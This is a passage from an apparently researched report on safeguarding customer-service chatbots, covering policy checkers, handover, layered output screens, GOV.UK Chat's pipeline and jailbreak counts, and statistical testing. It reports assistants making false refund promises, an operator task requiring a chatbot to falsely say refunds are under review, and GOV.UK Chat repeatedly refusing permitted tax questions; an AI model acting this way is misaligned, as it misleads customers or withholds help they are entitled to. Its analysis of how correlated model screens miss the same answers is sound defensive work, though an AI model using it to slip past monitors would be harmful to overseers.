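PolicyGuard still relies on a model's judgment. When customers falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, GPT 5.4's score on the refusal tasks fell from 100% to 87.5%. A model also wrote the checklist, which omitted one rule and allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four.

For a refund desk, PolicyGuard's more serious limitation is that it checks only commands. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not check a refund promise made without a command. If the assistant had no commands for making changes, PolicyGuard would never run.

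*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses rules that apply before the assistant issues any command. PolicyGuide turns the policy into a flowchart. Each time the customer writes, a second model works out where each request stands on the chart and tells the assistant what to do next. This helps most when the procedure is mostly conversation. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the assistant has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and check the result, often without issuing a command that would reach PolicyGuard.

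| Tasks completed in all four attempts | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 alone | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| With PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| With PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The telecom gain is large, and it covers procedure as well as results. In a separate check of telecom conversations, the share that reached the right result by the right procedure rose from 17.5% to 56.2%. On the airline's refusal tasks, however, PolicyGuide scored 91.7%, below PolicyGuard's 100%.

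Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect verifier can guarantee that the assistant follows the procedure only if the software consults it before every step at which the assistant could first go wrong. PolicyGuide does not meet this condition. It advises the assistant before each reply but does not check the reply, so a false promise can still reach the customer. It blocks the first unauthorised command after a customer's message but not an immediate second attempt. It also costs about 40 cents a conversation, or $40,000 a month for the airline.

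An airline can avoid some of this by having customers press a button to agree and use a form to accept or decline insurance, instead of saying so in the chat. Fixed code can then check for these choices and block the next step until the customer has made them.

### Handing over to a person

Requests that the code cannot decide have to go to a person. The airline can set fixed rules that hand the conversation over when the customer presses a button for a human, the output screen blocks two drafts in a row, or the booking shows a large schedule change. Other triggers, such as distress, need a model to notice them. In the banking test, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 searched for the escalation procedure when a customer became frustrated, while weaker models carried on as before.

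Chatbots can hand over to a person too early or not at all. An audit of 18 failed runs with PolicyGuide attributed ten to a premature transfer and eight to a missing one. Eighteen cases are too few to estimate how often either error occurs in actual use.

The employee can also take over a case that the chatbot has muddled. *CARE* (2026) describes a real conversation about an order that was paid for but never confirmed. The customer named one merchant, the assistant looked up an order from another, and the conversation went to a human before anyone had checked the right order. The airline should therefore give its staff the full conversation and the booking record, since a summary by the same model could repeat its mistake.

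Handover is itself an action, because it opens a case in the staff's queue. A chatbot that otherwise cannot act needs this one exception, or its statement "I've passed this to our staff" will always be false. The software should open the case and then display the case number, so that the model never has to report whether the handover succeeded.

If no staff are available to take over, a customer can lose money she was owed. Suppose she books by accident on Saturday evening and writes to the assistant on Sunday afternoon, but the staff don't return until Monday. Line 1 entitles her to a full refund when she writes, but the 24 hours it allows have passed by the time anyone reads her message. The airline can prevent this by counting her first message as the cancellation, as long as it tells her so and the staff know the rule.

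The queue also needs enough people. If 10% of the airline's 100,000 monthly conversations need a person for ten minutes each, the work takes about 1,670 hours a month and requires eleven full-time employees. With five, the airline would answer fewer than half of those conversations.

Some laws require access to a human. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation provides for human intervention in certain fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Under an EU directive that has applied since June 2026, people buying financial services online can ask for a human when the seller uses a chatbot. In the United States, a 2024 law requires larger airlines to give customers free access to a live agent at any hour.

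A person who approves whatever the software recommends adds little protection. Amer and colleagues argue that the people in charge need the information, time and authority to challenge a result, and that a token approval step is not responsible oversight. For example, an employee who approves 400 refunds in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each.

### Making every commitment wait for confirmation

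The airline could also decide that nothing the model writes counts as a commitment. It would commit to a refund only when its refund software or an employee confirmed it in a separate message with the amount, the payment date and a case number. The software can confirm simple cases at once, so only insurance claims and other exceptions would have to wait for an employee.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support assistant with a tool that looks for a customer's missing application for a referral bonus and returns a reply with the outcome and deadlines. The assistant quotes this reply word for word. It would be safer for the software to display the reply directly, since a model can misquote.

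Customers may not understand the difference between a chatbot's provisional answer and a confirmed one. Many have learned from online shopping that "order received" and "order confirmed" are separate messages, but an assistant that chats fluently about a refund does not look like a form awaiting approval. The judges in Hamm also thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. Someone who reads "You qualify for a full refund" above a small line saying "not yet confirmed" may well remember only the first sentence. The airline can check by asking customers after such conversations whether it has agreed to pay them. If one in ten of 10,000 customers a month wrongly says yes, 1,000 people could act on a refund that nobody has approved.

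A better design can put the confirmed refund on the button that cancels the booking, for example "Cancel this flight and receive $0". The customer then sees the true amount before she gives up her ticket, whatever the assistant has told her. This protects only decisions made with that button. Moffatt relied on Air Canada's chatbot when buying tickets at the ordinary price, and a customer who expects a refund may book with another airline before she cancels.

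A company can also use confirmation to avoid ever telling customers no. In one task set by Sadon and colleagues, the operator forbids the assistant to tell customers that their refunds were denied. The assistant must say that the finance department is reviewing the request, although nobody has sent it there. An airline that makes customers wait for confirmation should give them a deadline for a yes or no, and its software should alert a manager if the deadline passes without an answer.

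## How the protections work together in a live service

Operators combine protections in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose the airline puts two screens on its assistant's answers, and each misses 5% of the forbidden ones. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of forbidden answers get past both screens (0.05 × 0.05). If the second screen misses four fifths of what the first one missed, 4% get past both. The assistant in the earlier example writes 500 forbidden commitments a month, so about one a month would reach a customer in the first case and 20 in the second, compared with 25 for a single screen.

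### Why screens miss the same answers

Suppliers train their models on much the same text, so the same things tend to be difficult for different models. Some answers are hard for any screen to check, such as a promise spread over three messages. Two screens can also lack the same fact, such as who cancelled the flight, even if their models are very different.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different screens missed the same commands, using 560 AI agent commands that software should have blocked. Two language models used as screens each missed 10.5% of the commands. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4% on its own, but the patterns and one of the two models both missed only 1.3%, about the rate expected from independent errors.

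Yang expresses such results as a number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the screens' individual miss rates. Two independent screens score 2. The two models scored 1.3, and the patterns paired with a model scored about 2. The airline's two screens would score 1.07 in the 4% case, so the second screen would add almost nothing.

These results favour pairing a model with fixed rules, but the rules work only on problems their writers anticipated. The patterns missed 53% of commands from a field they did not cover. Adding patterns for that field cut their overall miss rate by a fifth, but the additions stopped nothing that any combination of three models would have let through. Promises of money are probably even harder to list in advance. For refunds, it is better to pair the model with code that calculates what the customer is owed from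 the booking record and blocks any answer that states a different sum. That code would miss a promise that states no sum. Yang also did not test the screens against attackers who adapt to them, and such attackers could look for messages that get past both the model and the rules.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of models and ρ the correlation:

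k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so an operator should not treat a unanimous verdict as proof.

Buying the second screen from another supplier may help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling e-commerce data, found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors of judges from the same model family and 0.34 across families. By the same formula, a pair from one family counts as 1.3 independent votes and a mixed pair as 1.5. Yang found no clear advantage from mixing suppliers. Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one large set, two models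 that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. Those models are old, and choosing the same wrong option is not quite the same as missing the same forbidden answer, but the trend is a reason to test each new pair of screens together.

### What a second screen costs

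Adding a second screen also increases false alarms, because a good answer then has to pass both. The airline could instead block an answer only when both screens flag it. The table uses the earlier figures for 100,000 answers: a 2% false alarm rate, $8 for staff to handle each blocked answer and $400 for each wrong promise. It assumes that the screens' errors are independent.

| | Wrong promises sent | Good answers blocked | Monthly cost |
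|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 25 | 1,990 | $29,700 |
| Two screens, either can block | 1 | 3,940 | $36,000 |
| Two screens, both must object | 49 | 40 | $23,400 |

At these prices, a second screen that can block on its own costs the airline more than it saves. It saves money only if a wrong promise costs more than about $665. A wrong promise could plausibly cost that much for an operator under a court order like the one in Hamm, where each repetition can bring a fine. For an ordinary refund desk, the more lenient arrangement is cheaper and blocks far fewer customers with valid claims.

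A screen can look better than it is if it passes hard cases to people. One of Yang's models asked for human review of 47 of the 560 commands. Its miss rate was 1.4%, the lowest of any screen, if those requests count as catches, and 9.8% if they count as misses. The lower figure is right only if somebody is available to review the commands, so an operator with an understaffed queue should use the higher one.

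### How GOV.UK Chat took shape

Few operators publish how their protections fit together. GOV.UK Chat has the fullest public account. The assistant answers only from published government guidance, has no access to anyone's personal records, and cannot make decisions or take actions.

The first prototype, from July 2023, used an OpenAI model. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes a trial to which GDS invited 1,000 users. Answers were less accurate than GOV.UK requires and included a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A well-known operator's reputation brings people to its chatbot but also makes them less likely to check the answers.

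In 2024, testers from across government provoked failures that GDS did not believe it could fix by rewording the system prompt. In July it decided to add a check that screens the chatbot's answers. It worried most about false alarms, and considered misses acceptable because the next pilot would be closed to the general public. That was reasonable for a small trial, but misses have to be given more weight when anyone can use the service.

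The GOV.UK Chat pilot began in November 2024. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reported that it was for up to 15,000 business users. GDS told the public beforehand, in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), that jailbreak attempts had succeeded in internal tests and that it could not fully prevent them. It also said that people who used the service in everyday ways were very unlikely to see harmful content.

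Two months later, GDS decided to publish the software's code but keep the prompts private. GDS's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that its testers had found the prompts gave an attacker a significant advantage. The prompts also contained inflammatory examples of what the assistant must not write. An operator can likewise keep its prompts private and still design its system assuming they will one day leak.

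By October 2025, GDS had moved the service into the government's app and replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. A question then went through these checks:

1. Fixed patterns look for phone numbers, email addresses and payment card numbers, and reject any question that contains one.
2. A model call decides whether the question is a jailbreak attempt.
3. Another call sorts the question. A greeting, a request for advice and a question about guidance each get a different kind of response.
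4. For a question about guidance, the software searches about 100,000 pages split into roughly 700,000 passages, and the model writes an answer with links to its sources.
5. A further call checks the answer against rules on matters such as personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric.

In the version DSIT documented, a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the questions, wrote the answers and checked them. The measurements of shared errors suggest that such a check will miss some of the mistakes the model made when writing. This matters more for factual errors than for breaches of a rule about political rhetoric, which the model can apply without knowing any tax law. A practical advantage of the arrangement is that the operator has only one model to test and replace.

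GDS made two other changes for questions the assistant could not answer well. In the first pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased the question, so GDS had the assistant ask for clarification. GDS also lets the assistant give a partial answer when the guidance covers only part of a question. Refusing would be safer for the operator but would leave the user without an answer. However, a partial answer is safe only if the user can see that it is partial.

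### What the pilots found

GDS reports results from two large pilots. In the web pilot, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions, and staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. In the app pilot, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks, and GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 that were within the service's scope.

Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools graded an answer as accurate only if it met every standard that GOV.UK applies to its published content. Many of the failed answers addressed only part of the question, so not all of the failed 10% were made up. However, the figure doesn't distinguish a missing detail about opening hours from a missing income limit, and only the missing limit is likely to cost someone money.

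The assistant answered 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the answers it gave, then out of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 got an accurate answer, nine got an answer below the standard, and 12 got no answer. People who hear only the accuracy figure will overestimate how many questions get an accurate answer.

GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts in the two pilots, about one for every 52 questions, and reported that its protections stopped all of them. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces an answer in which a minister makes the same claim for the October 2025 pilot alone. The significance of the figure depends on how GDS identified attempts. If it counted messages flagged by the input screen, the total leaves out any attempts that the screen missed. The result is much stronger if staff found the attempts by reading the logs, though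 they could also overlook subtle ones. GDS did review conversations by hand, but has not explained how it arrived at 508.

Most of those attempts probably came from curious members of the public. The AI Security Institute, whose testers are far more skilled, also tried to break the service. According to DSIT, the service was resilient overall in those tests, but there was no guarantee that every attempt would fail.

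GDS made the assistant available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS reported the same performance as in the pilot. The app had 563,000 registered users that month (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), so the potential audience was much larger than either pilot's.

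### Tests from outside

Criticism began on launch day or soon after. Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, told *The Times* that the assistant gave misleading answers about tax. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, a consultancy's commentary, describes an exchange in which someone on £99,000 a year asked how a £1,000 rise would affect their tax-free childcare. The assistant reportedly replied that they would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. But a parent loses the benefit when their expected adjusted net income goes over £100,000.

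This answer may have been correct, because a £1,000 rise takes the salary to exactly £100,000, which is not over the limit. But a few pounds of savings interest could put the parent over it, and the answer gave them no reason to check. DSIT disputed Neidle's account and told National Technology News that the responses were appropriate (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). Both positions are understandable if DSIT was judging whether the answer was true and Neidle was judging what a parent would do after reading it. Neidle's test is better for an answer with financial consequences.

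Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, writes that Neidle also reported incorrect guidance on capital gains tax. LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes, separately tested the assistant with common tax questions that May. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) reports that the assistant said no capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a large sum.

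LITRG also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay their winter fuel payment, and the assistant began its reply with a plain "no". That is right if the pension is the person's only income, but the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income. The answer went on to suggest checking this, but many people will stop reading after the "no". LITRG found some other answers helpful, including one about tax returns and savings interest. It judged accuracy on tax to be below 90%, but noted that its sample was much smaller than the government's.

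The consumer organisation Which? found omissions in an answer for landlords, but it also ran into excessive caution. When its reporter asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, the assistant refused repeatedly, at one point explaining that its answer might be unclear, misleading or professional advice. It still refused when the reporter asked instead about reducing the estate's value. Published guidance explains the tax's exemptions, so the assistant could have described them without recommending any. The output screen was presumably working as GDS had designed it, since the service must not give advice, but for the user the refusal was a false alarm.

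Most of these failures would get past every protection in the service. The childcare answer contained no personal data or political rhetoric, nobody was trying a jailbreak, and the assistant took no action. Restricting the sources did not help because the guidance included the income limit and the answer left it out. An operator with five layers may have only one, or none, that could catch a particular kind of failure, so it should list the failures it fears and count the layers that could catch each one. For the childcare question, a useful extra layer would be a fixed rule that any answer about eligibility must state the income limit. GDS is reluctant to add fixes for particular questions because its service covers so many subjects, but that reason does not apply to a refund desk with three rules.

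*Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from the British accountants' body ICAEW, points out that the assistant's source collection includes the tax authority's guidance but not its more detailed manuals, so the assistant may not suit complex questions.

Ian Murray, then a minister, defended the assistant as much more accurate than humans. The consultancy objects in its commentary that an employee can ask for more information, look up the person's circumstances or refer the case to an expert. This is fair, but employees also make mistakes, as the Canadian tax agency's staff often did. Settling the matter would require asking the assistant and the helpline the same questions.

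### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released a public test version of its chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website in October 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on the city's web pages for businesses. A notice warned that the chatbot might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content.

In March 2024, reporters from The Markup asked New York City's MyCity chatbot ordinary questions about the law. It told them that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York, with narrow exceptions. A jailbreak screen would not have prevented these answers, because the reporters used no tricks to get them.

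Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that the chatbot was wrong in some areas but kept it online, and the city strengthened its warnings. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down, partly to save money.

MyCity's main protections were similar in design to those of GOV.UK Chat. Both services relied on official pages and told users that answers could be wrong. The more important difference was how they were introduced. GDS found early errors by testing with invited users, decided that the answers were not good enough, and worked on the service for more than two more years before launching it. New York offered its test version to every business owner in the city while it was still learning what the chatbot got wrong.

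The reporters' results do not show that MyCity was less accurate than GOV.UK Chat, because neither the reporters nor the British critics chose their questions at random. But a business owner who followed MyCity's advice on tips would have broken the law, and a warning that errors are possible would not have helped the owner identify which answer was wrong.

### What the records leave out

People outside a service learn of its errors when someone recognises a wrong answer and reports it. Neidle and LITRG could do this because they already knew the tax rules. A parent who accepts the childcare answer may not discover the problem until the tax authority asks for money back, and a person who gives up a valid claim may never find out. The errors that become public are therefore those that experts look for, customers sue over, or people find funny enough to share. Counting them cannot give an error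 rate without the total number of answers, and a chatbot with few known errors may simply have few expert users.

The law also affects the count. Air Canada's error became public because Moffatt could claim the money back. Someone who follows a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the tax and may face a penalty. Which? thinks they are unlikely to be able to use the error as a defence, because the app keeps telling them to check the official guidance. Because compensation is unlikely, few users have a reason to bring a case that would put the mistake on record.

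Satisfaction surveys are a poor measure of accuracy. In the 2023 trial, nearly 70% of 157 respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In GDS's later survey of app users, the figures were 73% and 64%. Satisfaction did not rise, although accuracy had improved a good deal between the early versions and the later one. The samples were small and the users different, but people who cannot tell that an answer omits a limit will be as satisfied with it as with a complete one.

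A service's protections can also remove the evidence needed to check them. GOV.UK Chat stores a question only after it has passed the check for personal data. This is good for privacy, but nobody can later read the rejected questions to see how many were harmless. For example, a pattern that treats any 16 digits as a payment card would also reject a question containing the 16-digit reference from a vehicle tax reminder. This does little harm, because the user can delete the number and try again. But an operator whose screen blocks refund requests needs to keep those requests, with suitable protection, to find the ones blocked by mistake.

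Results from a pilot may not hold in live service. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, examined a different government tool, which summarises asylum cases for officials. It found that error rates were higher in live samples than in the pilot, and that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. GDS monitors its assistant continuously with automated tools that flag possible problems for people to review. If those tools are language models, they may miss the same kinds of errors that the assistant makes, and people are less likely to review answers that the tools don't flag.

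An operator might try to estimate its undetected errors from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. Suppose the airline's assistant made 200 false promises last month and two model reviewers each find 120 of them. If the reviewers err independently, about 72 promises will be on both lists, and the usual estimate of the total is 120 × 120 / 72 = 200, which is correct. If the reviewers tend to find the same ones, so that 100 are on both lists, the estimate falls to 144. Together they found 140, so the airline would believe it had missed only four false promises when it had missed 60.

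## What evidence would show that the protections work

The airline would count its false promises more reliably if people who know the refund policy read a random sample of conversations. It first has to decide what it wants to show.

A testable version of the claim that the refund assistant is safe might read:

> In English text chats with customers who are not trying to break its rules, the assistant promises money the customer is not due in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, and no more often than our staff do.

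This claim leaves out phone calls, where transcription adds its own errors, and attacks, because failures that attackers provoke have no stable rate. For attacks, the airline could instead claim that a skilled tester who has read the system prompt needs at least 40 hours to get the chatbot to make a promise that a reasonable customer would believe.

An assistant that declined every question about refunds would satisfy both claims, so the airline also has to show that customers who are owed refunds get them as often through the assistant as through staff. GDS dealt with this kind of trade-off by judging GOV.UK Chat on six criteria, including completeness and how often it answered. GDS wanted each new version to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others.

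### What a clean record can prove

Suppose staff read n conversations and find no false promise. If the true rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is the rule of three, and it works well when n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were claiming no deaths or complications in keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

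GDS says GOV.UK Chat stopped 508 jailbreak attempts, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3/508, or about 0.6% per attempt. This limit applies only to similar attempts, so it doesn't show how often expert testers would succeed. Even at 0.6%, someone making 100 independent attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

To show that its assistant makes fewer than one false promise in 10,000 conversations, the airline needs about 30,000 conversations without one, or nine days of its traffic. If staff find a single false promise, the number rises to about 47,000. Even an assistant that makes one false promise in 20,000 conversations, half the rate the airline allows, would get through 30,000 without one only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing the 30,000-conversation test, it would have to make no more than one in about 134,000.

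Staff also have to grade the conversations correctly. If they notice only half of the false promises, finding none in 30,000 conversations supports an upper limit of one in 5,000 rather than one in 10,000. The limit also applies only to the mix of customers in the sample. If 300 of the conversations concerned flights that the airline had rescheduled, then even with perfect grading the limit for those customers is 1%, a hundred times higher than for the whole sample.

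Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against another misuse, treating three as the most events a future sample will contain. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the next 30,000 conversations would contain four or more errors about 35% of the time.

### Averages and repeated trials

An average success rate does not show whether an assistant gets the same question right every time. If an assistant succeeds in 90% of trials and the trials are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. An assistant that always answers nine questions out of ten correctly and always gets the tenth wrong also averages 90%, but it would succeed eight times in a row on 90% of the questions. Its errors affect everyone who asks the tenth question, but they are easier to find and repair than random errors, which give every customer a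 one-in-ten risk of a wrong answer.

τ-bench came with a score that tells these cases apart. It is written pass^k and means the chance that all k trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a task with c successes in n trials, the estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. With four successes in five trials, six of the ten possible pairs contain no failure, so pass^2 is 60%.

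Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times each on a range of models. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, and on 47.5% of the tasks it succeeded all 20 times. If every attempt had carried the same independent risk of failure, the second figure would have been about 0.03%, so its failures were concentrated in about half of the tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but succeeded all 20 times on only 17.6% of the tasks. An operator who compared only the averages would underestimate how much the two models differ in consistency.

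When failures cluster by task, repeating the same tasks also adds less evidence than the number of attempts suggests. Claude Opus 5 made 10,140 attempts, but Li, Ko and colleagues report a margin of error about as wide as 610 independent attempts would give. An airline that asks its assistant 500 questions 60 times each has 30,000 conversations, but it can't use 30,000 as the sample size in the rule of three.

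### Four ways to test

Only a random sample of real conversations can show how often customers get a wrong answer. Graders need the refund policy and each customer's booking record. They need to read both flagged and unflagged conversations, and they shouldn't know which ones the screen flagged.

Before launch, there are no real conversations with the assistant to sample, but the airline can have it draft answers that nobody sends while staff keep replying to customers. This works well for a customer's first message. After that, the customer is responding to the employee, so the drafts no longer show how a conversation with the assistant would have developed.

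Simulated customers fill part of this gap. A language model plays the customer, following a short description of what the customer wants, and the airline can run thousands of these conversations overnight. The airline can also include situations too rare to appear in a month's sample, such as a passenger whose flight it has moved twice.

Simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, and when the assistant made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. Across tasks grouped by difficulty, the assistant's success rate with GPT-5.1 as the customer differed from its rate with people by an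 average of 17 points. The average difference between one batch of people and another was 8 points. The people were paid to play a part, so the gap may be wider with passengers who have lost real money.

How well simulated customers match real ones also depends on who the real customers are. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulated customers matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well. Changing the model that played the customer moved the assistant's success rate by up to nine points. Simulated tests also made the assistant look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest. An airline can use simulated customers to find faults, but it shouldn't publish the resulting error rate as the rate for its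 real customers.

Expert adversarial testing shows whether someone who tries hard can cause a particular failure. One success proves that the failure is possible and shows the airline what to repair. If no tester succeeds, the evidence is weaker, because it covers only people with the same skill, time and information. The share of attempts that fail means little, since a tester can try one hopeless idea fifty times. The hours the testers worked, what they knew about the system, and what they obtained are more useful to report. If a tester gets the assistant to offer a free aircraft, the airline should record that separately from a believable promise of $200, because no customer could rely on the aircraft offer.

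None of these three methods measures how a protection affects customers who give up. The airline can measure this by switching a screen on or off for customers at random. Any difference between the groups that isn't due to chance then comes from the screen. Comparing the month before the screen was installed with the month after would mix its effect with those of the weather, the season and any change of model.

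Suppose 95% of customers with valid claims get their refund when the screen is off, and 94% when it is on. The airline needs about 8,100 such customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 10,000 of them write in every month, the experiment takes less than two months. Booking and payment records show which customers qualified under lines 1 and 2 of the policy and which of them were paid, so nobody has to grade the conversations.

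An experiment that switches off the screen for false promises would expose some customers to those promises. The airline can avoid most of this harm by including only customers whose records already show a valid refund claim, since a chatbot that promises them a refund is telling the truth. The experiment then measures the harm done by false alarms but provides no evidence about false promises that the screen misses.

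### When a model does the grading

Having people read 30,000 conversations is expensive, so operators often use a language model as the grader. The share of answers it marks as wrong is not the true error rate unless the grader is perfect, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of errors the grader catches, and f the share of good answers it wrongly flags. Then

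share flagged = e × s + (1 − e) × f

The best checker in the Korean financial study caught 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 3% of sound answers. If 0.5% of the airline's answers contained a false promise, a checker with those rates would flag 3.4% of all answers, nearly seven times the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend measuring s and f on a set of answers that people have also graded, and then solving for e:

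e = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

This works well when errors are common. In one example, about 200 human-graded answers are enough to reduce the margin of error to five points either way.

When errors are rare, the correction is too sensitive to f to be much use. The formula returns 0.5% if the airline correctly puts f at 3%, but 1.1% if it puts f at 2.5%, and a negative rate if it puts f at 3.5%. People would have to grade about 4,500 sound answers to estimate f to within half a point. If they graded 4,500 randomly chosen answers instead, they could measure the error rate directly to within about 0.2 points, without a model.

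A model grader is more useful for deciding which answers people should read. Out of 100,000 answers a month, the grader above would flag about 3,400, including 405 of the 500 false promises. Staff could read all of those, plus a random 10,000 of the rest, which the airline needs in order to estimate how many false promises the grader missed. They would expect to find about ten in that sample, which scales up to about 95 across all the unflagged answers.

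### Testing again after a change

A new model in the assistant can also make the grader less accurate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a grader's error rates can depend on the conversations it reads, so an operator can't assume that rates measured on one assistant apply to another. For example, a new model might make fewer mistakes but explain them more persuasively, and the grader would then catch a smaller share. After changing the model, the airline therefore needs people to grade a new sample, even if the grader is unchanged.

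A newer model won't necessarily do better. In tests by Li, Ko and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed 68.1% of attempts at hotel and travel bookings, while the newer GPT-6 Astra completed 55.9%. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 completed 65.8% of attempts at car insurance tasks, up from 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. These tasks required changes to records, so the figures don't apply directly to an assistant that only answers questions. They are still a good reason to test a new model before switching to it.

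Some evidence remains valid after the airline changes the model, such as proof that the assistant's account cannot alter bookings. But the airline has to collect new evidence about what the model writes. It also has to do this after changing the system prompt, since one added sentence can affect how the model applies the others. After changing the documents, the airline should retest the questions those documents answer and a selection of others, because a new passage can push an old one out of the search results.

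The airline can retest the chatbot by running logged customer messages through the old and new versions and having staff read only the answers that differ in substance. It can then give the new version to 5% of customers before releasing it to everyone.

After release, someone will want to check the error rate every week. An ordinary 95% limit isn't designed for repeated checks, because each one is another chance to be misled by luck. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a confidence sequence, a running range that keeps its stated reliability however often people check it. This range is wider, so the airline needs more conversations to reach the same precision.

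### How often people make mistakes

To compare the assistant with staff, the airline needs to know how often staff are wrong, and it is easy to get a misleading answer. In early 2025, auditors from the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration posed as taxpayers on 91 unannounced visits to IRS walk-in offices. *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026) reports that they received full assistance on 61 visits, and staff failed to give the correct answer on 28 of those (46%). On another 19 visits, employees gave an incomplete or inaccurate reply in a brief exchange, often at the front desk. Security guards turned the auditors away nine times, and two offices were unexpectedly closed. Overall, 33 of the 91 visits (36%) ended with a correct answer.

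The auditors asked one of three questions on each visit, and one of them accounted for 20 of the 28 errors. In that question, a newly married person whose spouse's last refund had gone towards unpaid taxes asked how to get a share of any refund on their joint return. With different questions, the error rate could easily have been half as high. TIGTA also chose the offices based on where its auditors were available, and it warns against projecting the results to all offices.

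Employees were required to use software that would have led them to the right answer through a series of questions, but they didn't always use it. Giving people an approved source evidently doesn't guarantee that they will consult it either.

The agency's telephone staff did much better in another audit. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026) randomly sampled 200 recordings from nearly 3.8 million calls. Callers received inaccurate information in 14 of them, or 7%, which is consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 11%. Service was poor in 52 calls, most often because the call was cut off or never transferred, or the caller spent too long on hold.

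The gap between 46% and 7% probably has more to do with the tests than with the employees. The visitors asked legal questions to which they knew the answers, while many of the callers were asking about their own accounts. An operator could make the same chatbot look excellent or poor by choosing which figure to quote as the human error rate. The airline should send the same refund questions to its assistant and its staff, and have people grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. It should also count customers who never got an answer, since the difference between 46% wrong and 36% right depends on whether visitors who were turned away are included.

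### Rare errors that cost more than common ones

Some failures cost the airline much more than others, so it should compare them by expected loss (frequency times cost). The figures in the table are invented but plausible for a month with 100,000 conversations, and they again assume that a wrong promise costs $400.

| Failure | Times a month | Cost each time | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
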